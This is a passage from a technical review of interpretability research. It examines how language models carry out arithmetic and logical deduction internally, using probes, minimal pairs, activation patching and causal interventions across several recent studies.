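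The method uses *minimal pairs*, prompts that differ in a single token. Merin took 77 maths word problems and made ten copies of each, changing only the last digit of one number. Most problems had two such sets, each based on a different number. Since the ten copies are otherwise identical, any difference between their later states must come from that digit. Merin subtracted the average state of each set of ten, which removes everything the copies have in common, trained a probe on what was left, and tested whether it could read the digit in problems it had not seen. The table compares it with an ordinary probe, which receives one prompt at a time. Guessing would be right 10% of the time.

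| Model | Minimal pairs | Ordinary probe |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B (looped) | 0.92–0.97 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Ouro-2.6B (looped) | 0.79 on average | 0.14–0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.88 on average | 0.12–0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.85 on average | 0.13–0.27 |

All four models encode the digit at the last token, but the ordinary probe hardly finds it. Changing one digit alters the state only slightly, while changing the question alters it much more along the same directions. More training data helped only partly. With 45,249 training questions, the best ordinary probe identified the digit correctly 52% of the time, and only in the last layer of the largest model.

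Probes can also recover details irrelevant to the problem. Merin added a sentence about a park with "43 red benches" to the problems given to Ouro-1.4B. The minimal-pair probe recovered the number from the last token with at least 96% accuracy and the colour with at least 99%.

A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a value is missing. A successful probe is also ambiguous, because if the last token contains traces of every number in the question, a probe for their sum may be adding up those traces itself rather than reading a sum the model computed.

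### Four tests for a computed value

Merin proposes a series of tests for a candidate value, such as the sum a + b in a problem that never states it.

If a state contains nothing but separate copies of *a* and *b*, a linear probe can only add a score for *a* to a score for *b*, so it cannot compute every function of the two. For example, if each is 0 or 1, the probe cannot correctly identify in all four cases whether exactly one of them is 1. Merin therefore trains the same probe directly on the separate digits and calls its accuracy the *copy ceiling*. If a probe does better on the network's states, the network has combined the digits in some way.

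**Following the operation.** A network may combine two digits without computing their sum, and a general mixture makes a + b and a − b readable alike. Merin compares pairs of problem sets that differ only in the operation, such as "gave her 30 more stickers" and "took 30 of her stickers". After removing everything the separate digits explain, Merin measures how much of the remaining variation in the states each candidate accounts for:

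D₊ = share(a + b) − share(a − b), on the addition problems

D₋ = share(a − b) − share(a + b), on the subtraction problems

I = (D₊ + D₋) / 2

A network that makes differences easier to read whatever the problem asks raises D₋ and lowers D₊ by the same amount, so the bias cancels in I. To pass, both D values must be positive and I must be reliably above zero.

Some mixtures of the digits could follow the operation slightly by chance. To measure this effect, Merin generated 420 sets of artificial states that held copies of the digits and a random mixture of them, but no sum. I is easier to judge relative to N, the average share explained by the value each problem needs. The largest ratio I/N among these sets was 0.19, and Merin set the threshold at 0.30. None of another 420 sets exceeded it.

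**Use.** The last test is an intervention that Merin calls a *clamp*. Merin finds the directions in the state that vary with the candidate value and replaces the state's component along them with the one from another problem. If the network uses the value, its answer should change accordingly. The copied digits can vary along some of the same directions, so Merin first removes those directions. Otherwise the clamp might change the answer by changing a premise. Replacing the whole state is the positive control, and replacing random directions is the negative control.

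Merin applied the tests to Ouro-1.4B on word problems with the answer a + b − c or a − b − c. Just before the model wrote the last digit, a + b explained 0.6% of the remaining variation on addition problems and a − b explained 0.4%. On subtraction problems, a + b explained 0.1% and a − b explained 0.8%. That gives an I of 0.45% and an N of 0.7%, with a ratio of about 0.63 from the unrounded figures, so the value depends on the operation. But the effect is small, and because a + b equals the answer plus c, a state that holds the finished answer and a copy of c would look the same. The clamp changed the digit in only about 4% of pairs, against 0.3% for random directions, so it remains unclear whether the model uses the sum there.

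### Checking the tests on known cases

The first version of the operation test failed when Merin tried it on a value that was certainly present. Qwen2.5-7B solved two-step sums and wrote the intermediate result before the answer, so the test should have detected that result one token before the model wrote it. The digits were clearly combined, but the difference between the needed and the unneeded operation was 0.017, below the threshold of 0.05.

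That version compared how accurately probes could read a + b and a − b. Accuracy had reached its maximum because the state identified the pair of digits so clearly that the probe could read any function of them, including four random ones, with at least 99% accuracy. Merin replaced accuracy with the shares of variation described above and fixed the new rule before trying it on new cases. It passed on a later step in Qwen2.5-7B (ratio 0.65) and on the intermediate result in Mistral-7B (0.48). The Mistral case replaced one in which a smaller model made too many arithmetic errors to be scored.

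The new version has limits too. In the small transformers, it gave a positive result at every position where the value was present, even where the network didn't use it. It also gave a positive result in one of 270 sets of artificial states. The test detects whether a value is present, so only the clamp can show that the network uses it.

Merin gives the clearest demonstration of this difference by asking Qwen2.5-7B for the capital of the country in which a named city lies, using 1,038 cities from 25 countries. The model never writes the country. At the last token of the prompt, the country was readable with 92% to 100% accuracy from layer 12 on, but replacing the whole state there with the state for a city in another country changed nothing through layer 20. Replacing the state at the city's own name after one of layers 4 to 12 gave the other country's capital in 82% to 84% of cases. The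 clamp, which changed only the country's directions, did so in 79%, and changing random directions had no effect.

The model uses the country at an earlier token, but a probe can also find it at the last token. A researcher who probed only the last token might have concluded that the model uses the country there. The question resembles a two-step deduction, except that the model takes both steps from memory, not from rules in the prompt.

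A clamp can also have no effect even when the network uses the value. If the value's directions overlap heavily with those of the copied inputs, removing the copies may remove most of the value too. In the small transformers, one such correction left between 26% and 44% of the value's directions, and the clamp then detected a value in use in only three of five networks.

### Sub-answers before a written chain

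Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) asked in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* whether language models work out intermediate results before they write a chain of thought. A typical problem is "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?". The model writes out the steps, including "B = 5", before giving the answer. The researchers trained a separate probe for each variable, token and layer, and counted a value as derived once a probe exceeded 90% accuracy.

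Before Qwen2.5-7B began its chain of thought, the best probe decoded the sub-answer B with 50.5% accuracy and the answer A with 17.9%. During the chain, both reached 100%, and the other eight models showed the same pattern. Replacing internal states in the chain strongly affected the final answer, while replacing those in the problem text had little effect. Kudo and colleagues conclude that models compute sub-answers as they write, so the chain faithfully reflects the computation, at least in these controlled problems.

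They also included a variable that the answer does not need (an off-path fact). The probe's accuracy on it never exceeded 44%, and they suggest that the model may skip unneeded values. But this is poor evidence that the model selects what to derive while it reads, because before the chain, the probe's accuracy on the needed sub-answer in these problems was only 47.7%. The large difference appeared afterwards, when the chain included the needed value and not the other.

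Their 90% threshold is also too strict to show that information is absent from the model. When Qwen2.5-7B had to answer without a chain of thought, no probe passed the threshold anywhere, yet the model still solved 77.8% of the problems. In a replication, Merin found that the same kind of probe identified a digit copied from the problem with only 59% accuracy at the last prompt token, while a test using minimal pairs identified it with 100% accuracy.

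Merin then applied the four tests to these problems in Qwen2.5-7B. Before the chain, the model had combined the digits well beyond the copy ceiling, which might suggest an early sub-answer. The operation test was inconclusive. In a shorter format whose chain doesn't repeat B's equation, replacing the state at the end of that equation changed the sub-answer the model wrote in 96% of pairs. But so did replacing only the copy of the last digit, while replacing only the sub-answer's own directions, without the copy, changed it in 2%. A clamp that left the copy in place changed the sub-answer in 30% of pairs, which would have looked like evidence that the model had computed it early.

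Without a chain, a stronger test was possible. Take these two problems:

- A = 1 + B, B = 3 + 2: the sub-answer is 5 and the answer is 6
- A = 2 + B, B = 3 + 1: the sub-answer is 4 and the answer is 6

The network may carry the sub-answer forward through the tokens between B's equation and the token just before the answer. If so, replacing those tokens' states with their states from the second problem while the model solves the first should make it compute 1 + 4 = 5, which is the answer to neither problem. Merin replaced the states at all five tokens in every layer, and the model gave the predicted answer in only 0.2% to 0.3% of 1,000 pairs of each type. When Merin replaced the states at the changed digit instead, the model gave the predicted answer in 88% to 90% of pairs.

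The sub-answer alone therefore does not travel along that route, which supports the conclusion of Kudo and colleagues. In pairs with different answers, however, the same replacement produced the other problem's answer in about 8% of cases, so the tokens may carry a little information about the answer or about the combination of inputs. Most of this effect came from the "=" immediately before the answer, which arguably belongs to the output. When the model writes a chain, the tests could not show whether it holds a sub-answer before it starts writing. The retest covers one of the nine models and one type of problem.

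### Readable structure and wrong answers

What a probe can read also differs from what a network needs in a task with explicit hierarchical structure. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets. To choose the right closing bracket, the network has to find the last bracket still open. Probes could read how deeply each bracket was nested and how far apart two brackets were in the nesting, much as Hou and colleagues' probe read the height of a statement in a proof.

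Sharma and colleagues then removed the directions the probes had found. Removing the depth directions had no effect on accuracy in the harder versions of the task, and removing a few distance directions had almost none. Blocking attention from the closing position to the matching open bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, whereas blocking a random connection lowered it by 1.4. Using activation patching, they located the decisive step in the second layer's attention.

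Despite these results, depth and distance may still matter to the network. When the researchers intervened on the signals that attention uses to match tokens, the readable directions did help to steer attention. Removing a direction in one place may leave enough information elsewhere for the network to do the same job. The finding may not carry over to every network trained on the task, because these networks attended sharply to the matching bracket, unlike most of those that Wen and colleagues studied.

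A probe can also read out a conclusion when the network gives the wrong answer, as the ARC results of Hou and colleagues suggested for proof trees. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) studied prompts that assign a task to each of several names and then ask for the task of one name. In one set of 400 prompts, the fully trained Pythia-1.4B got 272 wrong, and a probe on its states picked the correct task in 225 of those.

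When a probe finds the correct label in a network's final state but the network answers wrongly, the output scores can still determine the correct label. For example, let the correct label Z be 0 or 1, and suppose the final state records it exactly. The output score is 0 for the label 0 and Z − 2 for the label 1. The second score is always negative, so the network always answers 0, which is wrong whenever Z is 1, while a probe on the state is right every time. But the second score is −1 when Z is 1 and −2 when Z is 0, so the information about the correct label is not lost between the state and the output scores.

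Ravulapalli and Chadha therefore compared a probe trained on the final state with one trained on the output scores. On 193 wrong answers, they found no detectable difference between them. The probes were right in only 14% and 18% of these cases, so the comparison had little power to detect one. Ravulapalli and Chadha also pushed the state towards the label the probe had read, which corrected 174 of 271 errors, while a random push corrected 21. The state can therefore control the output, but this doesn't show that the unaltered network uses the same direction.

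### Testing a deduction from A to C

These controls suggest how to test whether a network has derived C from the fact A and the rules A→B and B→C. A probe for the letter C can't show this, because C appears in the second rule whether or not it follows. The probe must instead predict whether C follows, on inputs where the answer varies but the number of facts and rules stays the same.

One design varies four words independently: the fact (A or X), the start of the first rule (A or X), the end of the first rule (B or Y), and the start of the second rule (B or Y). The second rule always leads to C. C follows in only four of the 16 prompts, where the fact matches the start of the first rule and the end of the first rule matches the start of the second. Knowing any one word leaves the chance that C follows at one in four. A linear probe given only separate copies of the four words can get at most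 13 prompts right, and always answering "no" gets 12. A score clearly above 13 on new words would show that the network has combined the premises.

The operation test adds a second set of prompts in which the first rule is "if not A, then B". In puzzles that count every unprovable statement as false, this rule applies when the fact is X and does not apply when it is A. Such rules go slightly beyond Horn rules, which have no "not". If the network's states represent "C follows", the combination readable from them should switch with the rule's wording. A general mixture of the words would make both combinations readable in both sets.

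The clamp needs a question whose answer is not simply "C follows", or it would face the same ambiguity as the sum in Ouro. The prompt could end with two more rules and ask which of their conclusions holds:

| | Prompt to be altered | Source of the new state |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | A | A |
| First two rules | X→B, Y→C | A→B, B→C |
| Does C follow? | No | Yes |
| Last two rules | If C then D; if not C then E | If C then F; if not C then G |
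| Correct answer | E | F |

If the researcher transfers only the component for "C follows" and the network uses it, the answer should change from E to D, which is correct for neither prompt. Transferring a finished answer would give F. Transferring a copy of one premise would leave the answer at E, because the altered prompt lacks both links of the chain and restoring one word would restore only one link. Transferring copies of both changed words would also give D, so the researcher must still remove the directions of the copied words from the component and check that enough of it remains.

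A candidate state would then fall into one of these classes:

| What the state contains | Beats the copies | Switches with "not" | Effect of the clamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copies of the words | No | No | None |
| A general mixture of the words | Yes | No | No clear prediction |
| "C follows", unused | Yes | Yes | None |
| "C follows", in use | Yes | Yes | The answer becomes D |

The researcher would need to repeat the tests at every token after the rules, because the geography example shows that the model can use a value at one token and leave it unused at another.

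Passing all four tests would show that the network derived C and used it, but not that it derived B first, since path merging could join the two rules before using the fact. The same 16 prompts can help distinguish these cases because they vary the two links separately. If the network merges the rules first, the joined link should be readable even when the fact is X and nothing follows from it. If it chains forward from the fact, "B follows" should be readable before "C follows", and clamping "B follows" in an early layer should change "C follows" in a later one.

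## Whether the results hold for large pretrained language models

Most of the networks described above each learned a single artificial task. Pretrained language models learn from ordinary text, so researchers study their deduction by giving them puzzles they were not trained on. So far, researchers have traced only deductions of one or two steps in such models. The best of this evidence fits a procedure that starts from the question, as in Brinkmann and colleagues' network. But problems this short can't show whether a model would chain a longer series of rules, merge them or derive everything.

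*Deductive Logic in Language Models* (Maltoni and Ferrara, 2025) describes a trade-off between studying small networks and studying large pretrained models. Researchers can analyze a small network in detail, and it usually solves its task almost perfectly, but larger models may work differently. Studies of pretrained models examine the systems people use, but only on simple problems, where the models often reach just 70% to 80% accuracy. These studies also often can't rule out that the models use a sophisticated shortcut.

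### A question about one of two rules

The most detailed causal analysis of a deduction in these models comes from Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *A Implies B*. Each of their puzzles has two separate rules and asks about the conclusion of one of them:

- Rules: if A or B, then C; if D, then E.
- Facts: A is true, B is false, and D is true.
- Question: is C true?

The prompt begins with several solved examples, which show the model how to write a minimal proof. Here the proof is "A is true. A or B implies C; C True." The rule "A or B implies C" is equivalent to two Horn rules, A→C and B→C. On puzzles with "or", Mistral-7B wrote correct proofs 70% of the time and Gemma-2-9B 83% of the time. Gemma-2-27B, tested on puzzles with "and" as well, wrote correct proofs 86% of the time.

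The analysis covers only the first word of the proof, which is "A" in this example. To write it, the model has to find the rule that concludes C, check which of the rule's premises is true, and choose that premise. Whenever the models got an "or" puzzle wrong, their first word was already wrong.

Hong and colleagues used activation patching. They changed only the question, from C to E, which changes the correct first word from A to D. They then ran the original prompt, but replaced one attention head's output with its output on the altered prompt, and measured how far the scores moved from A towards D. This had a large effect for a few heads, but replacing a feed-forward layer's output mostly had very little effect.

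### Locating, moving, processing and deciding

The important heads fall into four kinds, which act roughly in this order:

| Kind of head | What it does | Layers in Gemma-2-9B | Layers in Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locating | At the variable in the question, finds the rule that concludes it | 19–23 | 9–14 |
| Moving | Carries this information to the last token of the prompt | 20–24 | 13–15 |
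| Fact-processing | From the last token, looks up the facts about the rule's premises | 24–26 | 14–16 |
| Deciding | Attends to the variable that the proof should begin with | 28–30 | 17–19 |

In Gemma-2-9B, the main locating head puts over 85% of its attention on the conclusion of the right rule, the main fact-processing head puts about 60% on the right fact, and the main deciding head puts about 80% on the right answer.

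Hong and colleagues tested these roles with more specific changes to the prompt. In one test, they swapped the positions of the two rules, which leaves the answer the same, and then altered only the part of each rule's state that attention heads use to find it. In Gemma-2-9B, this affected the locating heads most, as one would expect if these heads search for a rule by its conclusion.

Another test swapped the truth values of A and B. In Mistral-7B, the fact-processing heads responded to the change in the facts, while the deciding heads responded only to what had reached the last token. The deciding heads therefore seem to get the truth values from the earlier heads rather than read them directly.

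They also checked whether these heads are enough to produce the answer. From the question onwards, they fixed the output of every other attention head to its value on the prompt with the other question, so only the identified heads could respond to the actual question. The table shows the resulting preference for the correct first word, as a share of the intact model's preference. A value of −1 means the model prefers the answer to the other question as strongly as the intact model prefers the correct one.

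| Heads that respond to the real question | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| All four kinds | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| All but locating heads | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| All but moving heads | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| All but fact-processing heads | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| All but deciding heads | −1.11 | −0.89 |

In Gemma-2-9B, 13 heads recover nearly all of the preference, and leaving out any one kind of head removes most of it. This is much stronger evidence than a probe or an attention pattern alone. But it covers only the part of the computation that depends on the question, because the rules and facts still pass through all the earlier layers as normal.

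The locating heads find a rule by its conclusion, much as deduction heads find an edge by its end point, so Hong and colleagues' result is good evidence that these models carry out one step of backward chaining. However, the four stages, which span 12 layers in Gemma-2-9B, make up a single inference, and the researchers did not test pretrained models on longer chains. A second rule might need another round of the same stages, or the model might handle both rules together.

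In Gemma-2-27B, some fact-processing heads influence the answer without going through the deciding heads. Hong and colleagues call this circuit more parallel than that of the 9B model. "Parallel" here means that the stages of one inference overlap, not that the model derives many facts at once or covers several rules in a layer. The larger model also has heads that attend to the words "and" and "or". Limited computing power made this analysis less thorough than the other two.

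### What happens to the other rule

The question is about C, but E also follows, because D is true and D implies E. Hong and colleagues call the pretrained models "lazy" because the important attention heads act mainly after the question appears. This would suggest that the models don't derive E in advance.

The main experiment can't establish this. The two prompts are identical up to the question, so under a causal mask the states at the rules and facts are the same in both runs. Swapping them would change nothing. If the model had already deduced that E is true at the end of "D is true", patching would not have detected it.

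The first word of the proof is also a poor place to look for derived facts. When the question is about E, the proof begins with the premise D, so a model that had already derived E would still have to output D first. It could store "E is true" without using it to choose this word. Hong and colleagues did not probe the pretrained models for E either, so their results leave open whether these models derive off-path facts.

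They did look for the other chain in a three-layer network they trained on a longer version of the puzzle, which has two facts in the chain with "and" or "or" and one in the plain chain. When the question was about the plain chain, a probe at the question found the first word of that chain's proof with over 97% accuracy, but found the first word for the other chain with only about 27%. When the question was about the other chain, no probe found the first word for the plain chain with more than 32.7% accuracy, which is about what one would get by picking one of the three facts at random.

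The small network therefore seems to select the chain that the question asks about. But the researchers probed only the tokens from the question onwards, so they may have missed traces of the unneeded chain at the tokens that state the facts. They also looked for the first word of the proof, not for the truth value of its conclusion. Hong and colleagues contrast this network with the "lazy" pretrained models because the small network's second layer already contains a partial answer. That partial answer also appears only after the question, so it is not evidence that the network derives conclusions before it reads the question.

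Hong and colleagues' prompt would suit an experiment that edits a derived fact. The rule D→E comes before the fact about D, so a model could record E's truth value as soon as it reads that fact. Researchers could look for the value at that point in the prompt, change it, and then ask about E.

### Stages in a wider range of logic problems

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) covers newer models and more kinds of logical expression. The researchers tested Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on 20,000 pairs of short prompts that use 11 laws of propositional logic. A typical one-step prompt gives "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B)", where ¬ means "not", and asks for C. The model must answer "True" or "False" without writing any steps. In a two-step prompt, it must first work out an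 intermediate value.

Many of these problems require the model to evaluate a formula instead of searching for rules that apply, so they resemble the deduction puzzles above less than Hong and colleagues' problems do. When the facts came first, both Qwen3 models answered about 87% of the prompts correctly, compared with 64% for Llama and 65% for Mistral. The researchers studied only pairs in which the model answered both prompts correctly, which were about 75% of the pairs for Qwen3 but 35% to 38% for Llama and Mistral.

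One experiment tested when the models use each part of the prompt by replacing that part's layer outputs, one layer at a time, with an average over the whole prompt. In Qwen3-8B, this did the most damage in early layers for the facts, middle layers for the formula, and late layers for the question. The order was the same in the other models, and when the formula came before the facts.

Chen and colleagues used activation patching to show that information moves through a few tokens. They changed a fact so that the correct answer flipped, then restored the original state of one token at a time. When the facts came first in the prompt, the most important tokens were the truth values in early layers, the formula's last token in middle layers, and the question's last token in late layers.

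The researchers call this pattern "staged computation". It shows that the models process the prompt in an orderly way, but it is little evidence of which deduction procedure they use. Information about the facts has to reach the final token before the model can answer, so almost any procedure would use the facts before the question. The stages also follow the parts of the prompt, not the steps of a proof, and the researchers did not test whether the model computes the intermediate value before the final one.

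The two-step problems don't always require two steps either. In one of the paper's templates, A is true, B is false, D is true, and C is defined as ¬(A and B). The question is whether "C or D" holds. Because D is true, the answer is "true" whatever C is. The same shortcut works in all three two-step templates that the paper prints. If the last variable is true and false equally often, the shortcut works for about half of the two-step problems. With the facts first, Qwen3-8B was slightly more accurate on two-step problems (87.6%) than on one-step problems (86.4%), which fits this explanation.

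### Returning to the facts

Chen and colleagues also found that restoring a fact's truth value still affected the answer in late layers, after most of the information had moved elsewhere. They call this "fact retrospection". It was stronger in two-step problems and, among problems with the same number of steps, for the laws that a model found harder. The average correlation between difficulty and this late effect was 0.45 across the eight combinations of model and prompt order.

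When the facts come first, the states at their tokens can't contain anything about the formula, so a late effect there means the model is still reading the premises, not a conclusion stored at those tokens. This fits a model that delays part of the work until it needs the result, though the model might also have derived the conclusion elsewhere and be using the premises as a second source.

The difference between one-step and two-step problems has a simpler explanation. In "C or D", the value of D is needed only for the final step, so the model may be reading it late for the first time, not rereading it. This objection applies only partly to the correlation among problems with the same number of steps. But that correlation doesn't show that late reading helps, since a model might read the facts for longer whenever a problem is hard for it.

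The researchers also removed heads that specialise in different jobs. Some attend to the commas between parts of the prompt, some move information within a part, and some look up truth values. In Qwen3-14B with the facts first, removing 32 heads of one kind changed the gap between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers as follows:

| Heads removed | Change in the gap |
|---|---|
| Looking up truth values | −0.58 |
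| Moving information within a part | −0.51 |
| Attending to commas | −0.21 |
| Random other heads | +0.05 |

The heads that look up truth values clearly matter in this model. The evidence is weaker for the others. Removing random heads also hurt Mistral's performance. In Llama, removing eight heads of any of these kinds lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 55.2%, and removing more made no difference. Chen and colleagues suggest that all four models use the same mechanism but that stronger models implement it more cleanly. Their results fit this suggestion, but would also fit weaker models relying on other methods.

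### Several candidates for one intermediate answer

*Distributional reasoning in LLMs* (Shalev, Feder and Goldstein, 2024) examines a different kind of two-step question, such as which letter the usual colour of a banana starts with. The prompt doesn't provide the colour, so the model has to recall that bananas are yellow before it can answer "y".

They put 6,547 questions of 14 types to Llama-2 (7B and 13B), Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Most of the questions ask for a fact about a celebrity's country of birth, such as its capital or calling code. To see which intermediate answers were active, they applied the model's final output matrix to the states in earlier layers, which gives every word a score at each layer.

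In the middle layers, the scores of several possible intermediate answers rose together. For the banana, the scores for "yellow", "brown" and "green" all rose, and in later layers they fell while the scores for the letters y, b and g rose. The researchers then fitted a linear regression for each question type to predict the final scores of the possible answers from the earlier scores of 117 countries. From about two-thirds of the way through the network, the countries' scores explained on average more than half of the variance in the final scores. For the first digit of a calling code in Llama-2-13B, they explained 86%.

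The same relation partly held for questions about made-up people, where the model had no correct answer to recall. The regressions fitted on real celebrities still explained more than 30% of the variance for these questions.

Shalev and colleagues conclude that the models follow several reasoning paths in parallel, with the second step operating on a range of possible results from the first. But they did not intervene on the models, and they acknowledge that their statistics don't show direct causation. For example, the person's name might activate the country and its calling code separately. Merin's test on capital cities provides better evidence that a model can use an intermediate country, though at an earlier token than the one where the answer begins.

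Evidence of several active candidates doesn't show that a model derives off-path facts. A celebrity has only one country of birth, so at most one of the active countries can be right, and the others are competing guesses at a single step. In exhaustive derivation, a network would derive both B and F in the worked example, which are both true, and would not be uncertain about either.

The closest parallel in deduction is a conclusion that several rules could support. In Hong and colleagues' question about C, either A or B could support the conclusion, and the model has to check which is true. A model might keep both as candidates until it has looked up the facts, without deriving anything the question doesn't need.

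Recalling a fact also differs from reading a premise. Attention can fetch a premise from the token where it appears in the prompt, whereas a recalled fact has to come from the weights learned in training. In Shalev and colleagues' experiments, the feed-forward layers were mainly responsible for replacing intermediate answers with final ones, but in Hong and colleagues' puzzles those layers had little effect. Results on recalled facts may therefore not carry over to deduction from premises, even in the same model.

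Puzzles about real categories can mix deduction with knowledge from pretraining. Maltoni and Ferrara note that a study of syllogisms in GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen and Llama found that this knowledge interfered with the deduction. Hong and colleagues avoid most of this interference by using single letters for statements, but this makes the puzzles less like ordinary questions.

### Choosing the next written step

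Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer. Maltoni and Ferrara call this "horizontal" reasoning, because it runs along the text, and call computation through the layers "vertical". Written steps shorten the vertical part, but the model still has to choose each step within a forward pass.

*Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) examines which parts of a written deduction are hard for a model. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 puzzles with solved examples in a symbolic format. Each written step lists the premises it uses, names a rule and states the conclusion. For example, the model writes that F and K, by rule 2, give E. The researchers recorded the probability the model gave each correct token and counted the token as uncertain if that probability was below 0.8.

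Most of the uncertainty came from three choices:

- which premise to use next;
- whether to stop after that premise or add another;
- which rule to apply.

Once the model had written the premises and the rule, the conclusion was usually nearly certain, so applying a chosen rule was the easy part. On these puzzles, Qwen3-8B got about 65% of the steps right and Llama-3.1-8B about 50%.

Nguyen and colleagues then used activation patching on pairs of prompts that differ in a fact, a rule or the search order shown in the examples. About 3% of the attention heads handled the retrieval of facts and rules. The heads that read the facts and rules were concentrated in earlier layers than the heads that made the choice. Disabling the heads they had identified sharply reduced performance on ProofWriter and another set of deduction problems, but only slightly reduced it on a test of general knowledge.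 Hong and colleagues also found that Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B reuse their locating and deciding heads when they write the rule after the first fact, so a model may repeat parts of one internal procedure for each written step.

How much the model must work out internally depends on what it is supposed to write. In the worked example, suppose it has written that B follows from A. A *breadth-first* search, which derives everything at one depth before going deeper, writes F next. Because this search writes out every derivation, the model doesn't need to know whether F leads to E. To write only the steps that E needs, the model has to choose B→C over A→F, so it must find out that B leads to E or that F does not. The proposed procedures for deduction within a forward pass are then competing explanations of how it makes this choice.

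In Maltoni and Ferrara's own experiments with small networks, a two-layer network without feed-forward layers learned to write out chains of up to five rules. They used six layers for Brinkmann and colleagues' trees, which are harder because the first written node requires a choice between branches. The networks could not learn either task from answers alone, except where flaws in the generated data allowed a shortcut. Maltoni and Ferrara argue that written steps in training helped the deeper network mainly by letting it learn easy problems before hard ones. Vompa and Tammet's networks had similar help because they learned direct answers alongside written derivations.

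The prompts used by Nguyen and colleagues give the model a breadth-first search to copy, so their results describe how it follows a given search order, not how it would find the needed steps by itself. Researchers could test this by asking a pretrained model for a minimal proof and lengthening a branch the proof doesn't need, while keeping the number of rules fixed. If the first written step became less accurate as the branch grew, the model would probably be searching ahead a limited distance. Researchers would have to score that step separately from the final answer, because a model that reasons at length could recover from a wrong first step by writing more.
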